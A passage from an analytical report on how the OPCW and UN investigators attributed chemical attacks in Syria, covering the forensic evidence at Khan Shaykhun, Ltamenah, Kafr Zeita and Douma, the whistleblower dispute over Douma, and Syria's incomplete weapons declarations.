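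The JIM also depended on the Council to renew its mandate. In its last report, in October 2017, it held Syria responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally and a permanent member of the Council, vetoed the resolutions to extend the mandate, which expired in mid-November. The vetoes left the existing laboratory results intact but prevented the same investigators from producing more.

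Other governments then moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In a special session on 27 June 2018, the members of the CWC instructed the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* notes that the decision passed with a two-thirds majority. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019. It investigates cases in which the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the JIM never reported.

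According to its first report, which the OPCW (2020) published in April 2020, the IIT can name people, units and governments if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe they were involved. It cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the treaty, because those decisions belong to courts and to the OPCW's member governments. The IIT passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. Its remit would also cover a rebel group that staged an attack with real chemicals, since releasing poison to incriminate an enemy is itself a use of chemical weapons.

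### Why sarin is easier to trace than chlorine

Sarin is incriminating wherever it is found, and it also contains by-products of its manufacture. These vary with the raw materials and the method, so a chemist can compare them with the by-products in a sample from a known source.

Investigators had such a sample for Syria because the OPCW had kept some of a chemical from which the government made sarin while Syria was giving up its declared stockpile in 2014. The JIM sent it to laboratories along with samples from Khan Shaykhun, and the samples matched. Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, described the comparison at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). Without Syria's declaration, the laboratories would have had nothing from the stockpile to compare, so the rules on possession helped investigators solve a case of use. The match also raised the question of whether Syria had withheld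 some of its stock.

Another clue was hexamine, an industrial chemical that Syria used in its sarin programme. Hexamine has many lawful uses, so finding it in soil would mean little by itself, but finding it with sarin and the by-products of Syria's own method of making sarin is much harder to explain by chance. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* calls the chemical sampling perhaps the most incriminating evidence against the government.

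A chemical match does not show who dropped the bomb, because somebody could have stolen the sarin. The JIM therefore examined eight explanations of the Khan Shaykhun attack, including a staged release. Two people had filmed explosions across the town that morning, and forensic institutes found no sign that anyone had altered the footage. Satellite images dated the crater to 4 April. Syria's own information placed its aircraft close to the town between 6.30 and 7 a.m.

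The JIM could not establish which type of aircraft had carried the bomb or whether it had taken off from Shayrat, the airbase that many suspected. Its experts could not rule out every other cause of the crater. Its investigators visited Shayrat but took no samples because they did not know where to look in an area of ten square kilometres. The JIM was still "confident" that Syria was responsible, a statement quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Syria Chemical Findings Demand Accountability* (2017). For the stolen-sarin theory to be true, the thieves must have released the sarin just as government aircraft were bombing the town.

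The IIT found the same chemical pattern in samples from Ltamenah, a nearby rebel-held town. It concluded that Syrian Su-22 jets from Shayrat had dropped sarin bombs there on 24 and 30 March 2017, affecting at least 16 people in the first attack and 60 in the second. One piece of evidence, a heavy metal fragment from the 24 March crater, reached the FFM only 11 months later. Someone could have tampered with it in that time, so the IIT used geolocated videos and interviews to trace where it had been. It set aside another fragment because it could not trace where that one had been. The full analysis of the sarin is in a classified annex open only to member governments, so outside chemists cannot check the strongest part of the case.

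On 25 March, between the two sarin attacks, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, which was in a cave on the edge of the town. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later. This attack was much harder to prove chemically than the sarin attacks, because chlorine reacts quickly and mostly becomes chloride, which is also in table salt. The IIT said that no single chemical could unequivocally show that someone had used chlorine gas, or where the gas came from.

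The investigators had to look for patterns instead. Soil near the cylinders at Ltamenah contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away, whereas natural variation would have scattered the high readings at random. The soil also contained compounds that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. But a medical expert thought the patients' symptoms were too general to attribute to chlorine with high confidence.

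The IIT relied on evidence of how the weapon was delivered to identify the attacker. Observers who warned civilians of air raids had reported two helicopters leaving Hama airbase for Ltamenah 15 to 20 minutes before the attack. Several witnesses described the same flight path. A forensic institute estimated from photographs that the hole in the roof was at least 50 centimetres wide, enough for a cylinder about 38 centimetres across. Chlorine delivered by lorry or left in a basement would have given investigators far less evidence.

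### The cylinder at Kafr Zeita

The IIT's fifth report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), shows how much investigators can now establish about a chlorine attack. It concerns Kafr Zeita, a town about 30 kilometres north of Hama. On the evening of 1 October 2016, as rebels were advancing on Hama, a yellow gas cylinder fell on a cave system that one rebel group was using, about 300 metres from a hospital. Witnesses smelled something like a cleaning product, and at least 14 of them saw a dark yellow cloud spread through the valley. Nobody died, but the IIT identified 62 people with symptoms, including 35 whose treatment it could document and whom it listed as injured.

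The team opened its inquiry in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. It reviewed over 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and used data from 13 samples. Twelve of the samples were new and came from the cylinder, which had been in the OPCW's custody since April 2017. Nine outside experts and specialists worked on the case.

The cylinder's markings indicated that it was made in 2001 for chlorine. In March 2026, the OPCW (2026) issued a correction stating that industrial cylinders have multiple uses and that the markings showed neither where this one came from nor what it contained in the attack. The conclusion therefore depends more heavily on three chemical tests.

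The simplest test was for chloride in the rust. In moist air, chlorine corrodes steel and leaves chloride behind. Two laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in rust from the neck of the cylinder as in rust from its body. Rust in a rural area far from the sea normally contains almost no chloride. The difference is consistent with a leak from the damaged top, but rust at the bottom rim also held more chloride than rust on the body. The cylinder rolled down a slope after it landed, which may have disturbed the pattern.

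The paint contained a more specific trace. It was alkyd paint, an oil-based type whose fatty acids react with chlorine to form a new compound. Chemists working for the IIT developed a method for detecting that compound and found 21 times as much near the cylinder's neck as on its body. But bleach, which contains a reactive form of chlorine, can also produce the compound, so someone who wanted to fake an attack could have poured bleach over the cylinder.

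The brass valve helped to rule this out. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas draws the zinc out of its surface, leaving a reddish layer that is nearly all copper. The metal inside the valve remnant was 62 per cent copper, while its corroded surfaces were about 95 per cent copper. A forensic laboratory then exposed fresh brass to different chemicals. Chlorine gas turned it red-brown within half an hour, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only a slight brown discolouration after a day. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show a red-brown valve.

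### Could somebody have staged it?

Syria's former government had denied ever using chemical weapons, so the IIT tested two ways the attack at Kafr Zeita could have been staged. In the first, someone would have brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley, battered it and applied chemicals to imitate a leak. In the second, someone would have brought a cylinder that had already released its gas in an earlier attack.

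An impact expert found that the cylinder's head bulged because the cylinder hit the ground at high speed. The valley had no building or cliff tall enough for such a fall, and the FFM had found no traces of explosives on the metal. A forger would also have had to apply several chemicals in the right places and amounts to reproduce the results of all three tests. That isn't impossible, but it would have required skilled chemists who could predict tests that investigators had not yet invented.

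The colour of the valve is evidence against the cylinder having been reused from another attack, because the red-brown layer soon disappears under pale corrosion. The IIT could check this against an attack on Saraqib, a town in Idlib province, on 4 February 2018. A brass valve there was red-brown less than 12 hours after the attack but had visibly changed two weeks later. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have leaked shortly before somebody photographed it, and the IIT knew of no other recent attack nearby that could have been its source.

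The most persuasive argument that the attack was not staged rests on the design of the metal frame around the cylinder. Nobody had recorded that design in Syria before, and government forces later used it repeatedly. A forger who wanted to blame the government would have copied a weapon it was already known to use. To stage this attack, the forger would have had to guess which design the government would later adopt.

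### From the cylinder to the airbase

The damage to the cylinder also helped identify the aircraft. An expert simulated more than 40,000 falls and found that the impact fitted a drop from a helicopter several hundred metres up, or from an aeroplane flying unusually low and slowly. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The size and weight of the weapon narrowed the possibilities to a few models, and the IIT settled on the Mi-8/17, a Russian-designed transport helicopter.

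Thirteen airbases lay within range. Opponents of the government held six but flew no manned aircraft. A seventh was too close to the front, and satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at only four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five of the observers on duty around Hama, consistently named Hama airbase. The IIT concluded that the helicopter had come from there and had operated under the Tiger Forces, a government unit fighting to hold back the rebels. It could not trace the specific order, but it learned that the high command had given field commanders authority to use chlorine.

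The evidence that the helicopter was Syrian is less secure than the chemical evidence. Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, and the IIT ruled out a Russian helicopter because no information pointed to one, which is weaker than positive evidence of a Syrian one. The team had a recording said to be of the pilot talking to the control tower at Hama but could not authenticate it. The airbase's flight records for 1 October show no Mi-8/17 taking off at a suitable time. Experts told the IIT that Syria kept chemical missions secret and might well have left one out of the log. That is plausible, but it means the missing entry could not count against the conclusion, even though a matching one would have supported it. The strongest support is that the IIT had already attributed later attacks with the same type of weapon to Syrian helicopters on separate evidence.

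Syria itself supplied those flight records. After Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024, the new authorities promised the OPCW full access. IIT members visited twice in 2025, and in September officials gave them information and original documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT inquiry. Mulet told the Security Council in 2017 that Assad's government had cooperated fully with the JIM. The JIM still found against the government, which may help explain why it shut out the IIT. Even in 2025, poor security kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita.

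### Who was named, and how long it took

SIPRI's list of the JIM's findings and the IIT's five reports together cover 13 attacks. They attribute ten to the Syrian government and three to Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria.

| Place | Date of attack | Agent | Held responsible | Named by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government | JIM, 2016 | over 2 years |
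| Sarmin and Qmenas (two attacks) | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | JIM, 2016 | about 1½ years |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | JIM, 2016 | 1 year |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | IIT, 2024 | about 8½ years |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | JIM, 2017 | 13 months |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2026 | over 9 years |
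| Ltamenah (three attacks) | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin; chlorine on 25 March | Syrian government | IIT, 2020 | 3 years |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | JIM, 2017 | under 7 months |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2021 | over 3 years |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2023 | nearly 5 years |

The Umm Hawsh case shows that investigators can also name an attacker that has no air force. Two women there developed blisters after cleaning a black substance off a wall that a mortar shell had hit. The makeshift shells could fly only one or two kilometres, and the damage indicated that they had come from the east or southeast, where Islamic State held the ground. The Syrian government, which was willing to use the system against its enemies, had brought the case to the FFM.

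The delays have grown, but not only because the later cases were harder. The IIT did not exist until 2019, and it had to wait for the FFM, which took more than five years to report on Kafr Zeita. The end of the JIM also added to the delays. A leader in 2016 who expected nine years to pass before an official body blamed his forces for a chlorine attack would have been realistic in at least one case. Other governments can act on their own intelligence much sooner, but their opponents can then dismiss the accusation as propaganda.

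Independent researchers have counted many more attacks. Human Rights Watch had listed 85 by early 2018. *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a study by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, counted at least 336 and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government and the rest to Islamic State. Both counts include attacks backed by weaker evidence than the IIT requires, and a full inquiry might not confirm some of them. But the UN and the OPCW have named a culprit for fewer than one in six attacks even by the lower count, and for about one in 26 by the higher.

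The official cases are not a representative sample either. The IIT chooses incidents partly for their severity and partly for the amount of reliable evidence, so the ten-to-three split is weak evidence of how often each side used gas. Investigators will probably never officially name who carried out a small nighttime chlorine attack that left a few people coughing if nobody kept the cylinder.

Ghouta, the deadliest attack of the war, is also missing from the table. The JIM and the IIT could take up only cases the FFM had confirmed, and the FFM did not yet exist when the attack happened in August 2013.

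## The dispute over the Douma attack

In early April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, the area outside Damascus that sarin rockets had struck in 2013. Government forces had besieged the area for five years, and about 70,000 people remained inside. Talks between Russian mediators and Jaysh al-Islam, the Islamist group that controlled the town, broke down on 6 April, and air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, residents reported a gas attack. Rescuers found dozens of bodies in an apartment block that had a yellow gas cylinder on its rooftop balcony. A second cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building a few hundred metres away.

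Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning. Syria and Russia later argued that using gas would have been militarily and politically pointless. But people who knew about the talks told the IIT that the gas attack and the threat of heavier shelling had played a key role in the group's decision (OPCW, 2023). If they were right, the attack helped the government secure the surrender within hours. On 14 April, the United States, Britain and France punished the government with air strikes on a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs, before any OPCW inspector had seen either of the two buildings in Douma.

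### Who controlled the evidence

Jaysh al-Islam controlled Douma at the time of the attack, and Russian and Syrian forces took over within days. Russian officers visited the apartment block on 9 April, and the Russian defence ministry announced the same day that its representatives had found no casualties and no sign of chemical weapons. By 12 April Russian military police were patrolling the town. FFM inspectors first reached the apartment block on 21 April and the second building on 25 April, 14 and 18 days after the attack. Santiago Oñate, the head of the IIT, said in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* (2023) that the inspectors had not been allowed in sooner.

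Both sides therefore had time to tamper with the scene. The gas was long gone, so the inspectors had to look for the compounds it leaves behind. They took 64 samples from the two buildings, including concrete, wood, fabric and paint.

Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist on the FFM, wrote most of the first draft report, which ran to more than 100 pages. In July 2018 the OPCW published parts of it as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. This account comes from *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), an article on Al-Bab, a website that has long argued against claims that the attack was staged.

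In its final report, on 1 March 2019, the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, a term that covers bleach as well as chlorine gas, and the FFM thought the chemical was likely the gas. It considered it "possible" that the chemical came from the cylinders. It did not find that anyone had used a nerve agent.

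The Syrian government kept the cylinders, telling the OPCW in May 2018 that it had stored them securely for its own investigation. It never shared the results. In July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders the month before. The IIT, which was never able to enter Douma, had to work from the FFM's samples, measurements and photographs. The OPCW had custody of the Kafr Zeita cylinder, which allowed tests on its paint and brass, but the IIT could not repeat those tests on the Douma cylinders.

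### The chemical evidence

On 27 January 2023 the IIT attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. It had reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter from Dumayr airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders between 7.10 and 7.40 p.m. Chlorine from the first had killed 43 people in the apartment block, all of whom the team could name. The second had leaked slowly, mildly affecting the first people to arrive. The IIT had assessed 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples and more than 19,000 files, and consulted ten experts.

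Much of the chemistry concerned chlorophenols, which form when chlorine reacts with phenols in materials such as concrete and wood. Each extra chlorine atom is harder to attach. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms, but the IIT's chemist found no scientific record of it producing tetrachlorophenol, which has four. Concrete from the room beneath the rooftop cylinder contained both. Concrete from across the street contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, and a control sample from 20 metres from the entrance had no reportable chlorophenols, a pattern that fits a gas spreading from the roof.

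Tetrachlorophenol is also an impurity in an old pesticide used to preserve wood, but none of the samples from the block contained the pesticide's main ingredient. A more serious weakness is that a third party, not the inspectors, collected the concrete that contained tetrachlorophenol. The IIT could, however, trace who had held it since its collection on 8 April. The inspectors' own samples from the second building partly offset this weakness, since a pillow cover and paint from the bedroom wall also contained tetrachlorophenol.

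Conifer wood from the basement of the apartment block and from the bed in the second building contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which forms when chlorine reacts with a compound in the resin. According to the IIT, chlorine gas is the only chemical that produces both on its own. Scientists had not described this combination before the attack, so a forger is unlikely to have known to fake it. For the same reason, little independent research supported the test.

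A simpler piece of evidence is the frost on the cylinder, visible in a video filmed at the apartment block about an hour after the attack. Liquefied gas cools its container sharply when it escapes quickly. The IIT verified the video's metadata, and it is hard to see how carrying an empty cylinder upstairs and pouring bleach around it could have produced the frost.

The IIT also considered whether someone had brought in the bodies. Medical staff reported no signs of wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel, and the verified images showed none. Some of the dead were in complete rigor mortis when rescuers carried them out in the early hours of 8 April, so the IIT concluded that they had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. This rules out corpses gathered over several days, but does not by itself exclude people who had died of some other cause that afternoon.

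### Did the cylinders fall from a helicopter?

The case against the government depends heavily on whether the cylinders were dropped from the air, because the rebels had no helicopters. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, studied the two cylinders and concluded that both were more likely placed by hand. A group of academics sceptical of the chemical attacks published his leaked 15-page paper in May 2019.

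Henderson calculated that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more would have gone right through the roof of the apartment block, but this one was resting in the hole. In the second building, the cylinder was on a bed across the room from the hole in the ceiling, with its valve intact. Henderson could find no way for it to have passed through the hole in that condition or bounced sideways onto the bed.

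The IIT's experts replied that Henderson had given no reason for choosing 500 metres. The choice matters a great deal. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height h hits the ground at a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fall of 500 metres gives about 99 metres per second. The IIT's ballistics expert found that a speed of 55 metres per second, with the nose pointing down at 45 degrees, would have made a crater like the one on the roof. Without air resistance that takes a fall of about 154 metres, and the IIT's simulation put the height at around 175. Henderson's calculation is therefore evidence against a drop from high altitude, but not against a drop from a low-flying helicopter.

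The same formula helps to rule out a drop from a neighbouring building. The only taller building close enough to the bedroom was no more than 16 metres higher, so a cylinder dropped from it would have hit the roof at less than 18 metres per second, and it needed at least 50 metres per second to break through. When engineers dropped a replica cylinder from 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, it did not go through.

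Someone could still have laid a cylinder in a hole that an ordinary shell had made earlier. The IIT's experts considered this highly unlikely because the steel bars in the rooftop crater bent inwards, the damage did not match an explosion and both cylinders had dents consistent with a long fall. They also pointed out that each assembly weighed nearly 300 kilograms and that somebody would have had to carry it up several flights of stairs during a bombardment. The weight argument is weaker because it assumes a full cylinder and a forger could have used an empty one, although an empty cylinder would not have frosted over.

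The second cylinder and its metal frame were originally 167.5 centimetres long, slightly longer than the 166-centimetre hole. The experts estimated that the impact had bent the fins and shortened the cylinder and frame to about 150 centimetres, short enough to fit through the hole.

Their explanation of how it reached the bed is less convincing. They suggested that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, turned over, bounced off the floor and came to rest on the mattress. Damage to a shower unit fits this, but the IIT itself called the bounce only "conceivable". Its trajectory expert also ran almost 80,000 simulations, in which changing the angle of release by four degrees could turn a flat landing into a nose-first one. This shows how one helicopter could have dropped both cylinders. But because such a small change can produce either landing, the simulations show only that the drop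 was possible, not that it happened.

The flight records are better evidence that it did. They show no helicopters over Douma between 5.40 and 7.04 p.m., then at least 11 in the following hour. Of the seven airbases within range, only Dumayr was active at the time.

In 2019 the OPCW answered Henderson on procedural grounds, telling him that his paper touched on who was responsible, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that he should give it to the new IIT. This reasoning is only partly persuasive, because the FFM had itself commissioned three outside experts to study the impacts and drew on their work in its final report. The OPCW published its detailed answer in 2023, nearly four years after the leak.

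### The German toxicologists' objection

The dissenters' best evidence concerns the bodies. In June 2018 Whelan and OPCW colleagues travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists. According to leaked documents described by Aaron Maté, a journalist who has championed the dissenters at the American news site The Grayzone, the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. Chlorine usually gives people time to flee, but these victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in heaps in the middle of two rooms, with foam pouring from their mouths and noses. The head of the OPCW's laboratory recorded that the experts had also raised the possibility that the attack was staged.

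Whelan put the Germans' opinion in his draft. The FFM left both the opinion and the trip out of the final report. If chlorine could not have killed these people and the laboratories had found no nerve agent, readers had good reason to want to know what the Germans thought.

Whelan (2026) also objects that the final report left out how low the trichlorophenol levels were. He says they were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment. He says that in his letters to the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, he was challenging the handling of the investigation, not necessarily the claim that a chemical attack had taken place. His draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths but did not rule out a chemical attack.

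In its discussion of the symptoms, the IIT answered the medical argument without mentioning the Germans. It gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case. At 25 to 50 parts per million, chlorine causes fluid to build up in the lungs over three or four hours, but above 400 it kills within minutes. The IIT put the concentration in the apartment block at 1,000 or more. Two computer models of the gas indicated that people on the third floor had about 20 seconds to escape and those on the second about a minute. Some residents probably climbed towards the cylinder, because the standard advice in a chemical attack was to leave the basement and go up.

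This would explain why the victims died so quickly and why they did not escape. The IIT also attributed the foam to acids that form when chlorine meets moisture in the body. Maté complains that the IIT's toxicologist never addressed the foam, but the report does discuss it, though mostly without attributing the explanation to that expert.

Some gaps remain. Nobody measured the gas at the time, so the argument for rapid death depends on estimates of how much the cylinder released and how it spread. The IIT listed pinpoint pupils, which are more typical of nerve agents, among the victims' symptoms but did not explain how chlorine would cause them. It also did not address the heaps of bodies. Its comparisons of trichlorophenol between samples are good evidence against natural background, but it published relative levels instead of concentrations, so an outside chemist cannot check Whelan's claim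 directly.

The OPCW has never publicly explained why the final report left out the German consultation, or why its later toxicologist reached a different conclusion from the Germans. But the theory that the attack was staged also has a large problem, because at least 43 people died, apparently without wounds, and the dissenters have not said what killed them.

There is a separate dispute over whether officials doctored Whelan's draft. Maté says senior staff prepared an altered version that overstated the evidence, and that Whelan stopped its release at the last minute. The OPCW says Whelan and his fellow drafters agreed in writing to the interim report it published. Both statements could be true, because they concern different versions. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argues that the leaks disprove the accusation of doctoring.

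### What the tribunal decided

In February 2020 an internal OPCW investigation accused Henderson and Whelan of deliberately breaching confidentiality, but found too little evidence to conclude that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper. Arias told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers* contrasts this remark with Henderson's account to members of the UN Security Council. The OPCW barred Whelan from working for it again.

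Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. It set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000.

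The ruling attracted little attention until 30 April 2026, when Maté published an article by Whelan about it. Supporters then presented the ruling as proof of a cover-up. But the tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma, as even Almassian acknowledges in *Whistleblower Vindicated*.

The claim that the OPCW "admitted" suppressing evidence is based on its pleadings in the case, not on the judges' findings. The OPCW complained that Whelan's letters to Arias contained protected information from toxicology experts that was "not included in the Final Report". This confirms that the consultation took place and that the FFM left it out, but not that the Germans were right or that the FFM had a bad reason for omitting it.

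The case also revealed an August 2019 email in which Arias's chief of cabinet told two staff members that the director-general did not want them to engage with Whelan. Although the organisation had reason to be careful with a former employee while investigating a leak, Whelan had been asking for a scientific answer since March. In the only reply he describes getting from Arias, Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

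### The Syrian and Russian campaign

Syria and Russia had an interest in denying the attack whatever the science showed. They said rebels and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged it with Western support. When the OPCW asked both governments for evidence in 2021 and 2022, Syria did not reply and Russia answered that the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team had no legal basis.

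After a video from Douma's field hospital spread online, Syrian security officials summoned the medical staff who appeared in it. Two doctors and a nurse describe their interrogations in AFP's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024). One doctor said his interrogator had a gun on the table, pointing at him. Another said officials told him they knew where his family lived. When questioned, the medics denied that there had been a chemical attack and blamed the breathing trouble on dust and smoke. State television broadcast edited footage of their answers.

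Officials then sent the medics to meet the FFM at a Damascus hotel with recorders in their pockets or orders to record the interview on their phones. On 25 April 2018 they left for The Hague by way of Moscow. They expected to speak to investigators in private but found themselves in front of OPCW member states.

They told this story two weeks after Assad fled, when accusing him was safe and perhaps advantageous. But the IIT had reported almost two years earlier that several sources had described threats against medical staff and rescuers. Coerced denials take away most of the value of the testimony in The Hague, though they do not prove that the attack happened.

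In April 2018 Dutch authorities also caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters. Douma may not have been their target, because the OPCW was also handling the Skripal poisoning in England. On 26 April 2019, before Henderson's paper became public in May, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. Al-Bab takes this as a sign that Moscow had already seen the paper. If so, Russia had access to at least one OPCW document, but that does not affect the quality of Henderson's calculations.

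Russia never accepted the result. When the IIT presented its findings in New York in February 2023, the Russian ambassador objected to Oñate's presence at the meeting, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023). The condition set out earlier treated the chance that an attribution would be accepted as a single number, but in Douma it depended on which government was judging. The United States, Britain and France had reached their conclusions within a week and acted without waiting for the OPCW. A leader considering an attack mainly needs to know what governments that might retaliate will believe, and the claims of staging did not persuade those three.

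### Secrecy and public trust

The medics' experience shows why the OPCW kept its witnesses anonymous. Their relatives lived in areas the Syrian government controlled, and the IIT avoided contacting potential witnesses whom it might endanger. The OPCW also withheld the names of its experts to protect them from interference.

But the secrecy covered scientific reasoning as well as people. In 2019 anyone could read Henderson's full case against an air drop, but the three expert studies that supported one were confidential, and they were still not public when the IIT reviewed them for its 2023 report. Readers had to trust the OPCW's summary while two of its own inspectors were telling them not to trust it.

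Arias made this harder by overstating the findings. The IIT had called manual placement "highly unlikely", but he told the UN Security Council that its work had proved such staging impossible. He also said the FFM had determined that chlorine gas was used, but the FFM had written only that this was likely. The OPCW could have published the Germans' reasoning, and its reasons for setting it aside, without naming any witnesses.

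## The chemical weapons Syria hid from inspectors, 2013–2026

Until 2013 the Syrian government denied having chemical weapons, including in a formal statement to a UN Security Council committee. It reversed itself within weeks of the sarin attack on Ghouta and the American threat to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September 2013 it acceded to the CWC and admitted to a programme more than 40 years old (Arias, 2024, *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*).

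On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set out how Syria was to give up the programme. The Security Council unanimously backed the plan the same day in Resolution 2118 (Scoop, *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, 2026). Inspectors gained a right of immediate access to any place in Syria, without the delays that the CWC allows in a challenge inspection.

The Security Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria broke the agreement or anyone in the country used chemical weapons. But this required another resolution, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions.

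Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors rather than finished agents. A joint OPCW–UN mission oversaw their removal during the country's civil war, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

### What the declaration left out

Checking a declaration is partly an exercise in accounting. The amount of agent and precursors that should remain is

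R = P − L − D

where P is everything the programme ever made or bought, L is what it used up, lost or destroyed before inspectors arrived, and D is what it handed over. If the declaration is complete, R is zero. Inspectors could measure D themselves, but for P and L they depended on Syrian records and on the memories of Syrian officials. An error of 5 per cent in a total of 1,300 tonnes would be 65 tonnes, probably enough for many attacks. Arias described both kinds of gap: weapons that Syria might never have declared, and weapons it had declared but whose fate the OPCW could not verify.

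In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve these gaps. The team took samples at declared sites, interviewed people from the programme and compared the results with the documents Syria supplied. For example, Syria had declared that one plant had never made chemical weapons. In 2020 the OPCW reported that samples and other information indicated the plant had been used to produce nerve agents or load them into weapons.

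Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024, each time acknowledging something it had left out, according to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* by the Syrian human rights campaigner Fadel Abdulghany. The government had 30 days to write its first declaration, during a war, which could explain a few honest corrections but less easily explains 20 over a decade.

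The team had also raised 26 issues with the declaration. Abdulghany calls all of them unresolved, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts seven as resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

The inspectors were formally entitled to go anywhere, but Assad's government refused to admit one of the assessment team's leading experts and kept the IIT out altogether. As access shrank, the OPCW cut its presence and spending in Syria by more than 80 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and from 2022 it had no permanent staff there. It could say that Syria's declaration was not accurate and complete, but it could not produce a hidden bomb as evidence.

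### From use to possession

The attacks were the best evidence of a hidden arsenal. "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed," Arias told the Executive Council in December 2024. Syria had given up its declared stock in 2014. In March and April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The government must therefore have breached the convention, either by keeping back some sarin or the means to make it, or by rebuilding the capability after 2014.

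The argument holds only if Syria carried out the attacks, which Russia disputes, and did not get the sarin from another country. The Khan Shaykhun samples chemically match Syria's own stock, which makes a foreign supplier unlikely.

Chlorine attacks support the inference much less strongly, because the government could have bought the chlorine from a civilian supplier the month before. In that case, inspectors would learn nothing from the attack about what had survived from the old programme.

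Even a sarin attack shows only that some sarin existed, not how much remained, where it was, or whether it was old or new. A few bombs' worth would explain all three sarin attacks that the JIM and the IIT attributed to the government. The evidence also comes only after people have died. Had the government left its remaining sarin in storage, the OPCW would have had little evidence of it except the gaps in the accounts.

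On 9 July 2020, three months after the IIT's report on Ltamenah, the Executive Council acted on this reasoning and formally gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and kept the weapons used there, declare everything it still had, and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these.

In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. Newsday reported that they had never done this to a member before. But the penalty was slight. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to Abdulghany in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. In the condition set out earlier, C was small even where attribution was good.

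### Searching after Assad

Israel began bombing Syrian military sites, including suspected chemical stores, almost as soon as Assad fled in December 2024. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep weapons away from radicals. Arias warned that such strikes could spread contamination, destroy evidence of past attacks and allow dangerous chemicals to go missing. On 25 December the New York Times reported that no remnants of the stockpile were known to have been found, according to *Fate of Syrian Chemical Weapons Uncertain After Assad's Fall* (Rozei, 2025).

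The new authorities, under President Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. The agent found in August 2025 had come from decaying buried barrels, and samples taken from the barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent.

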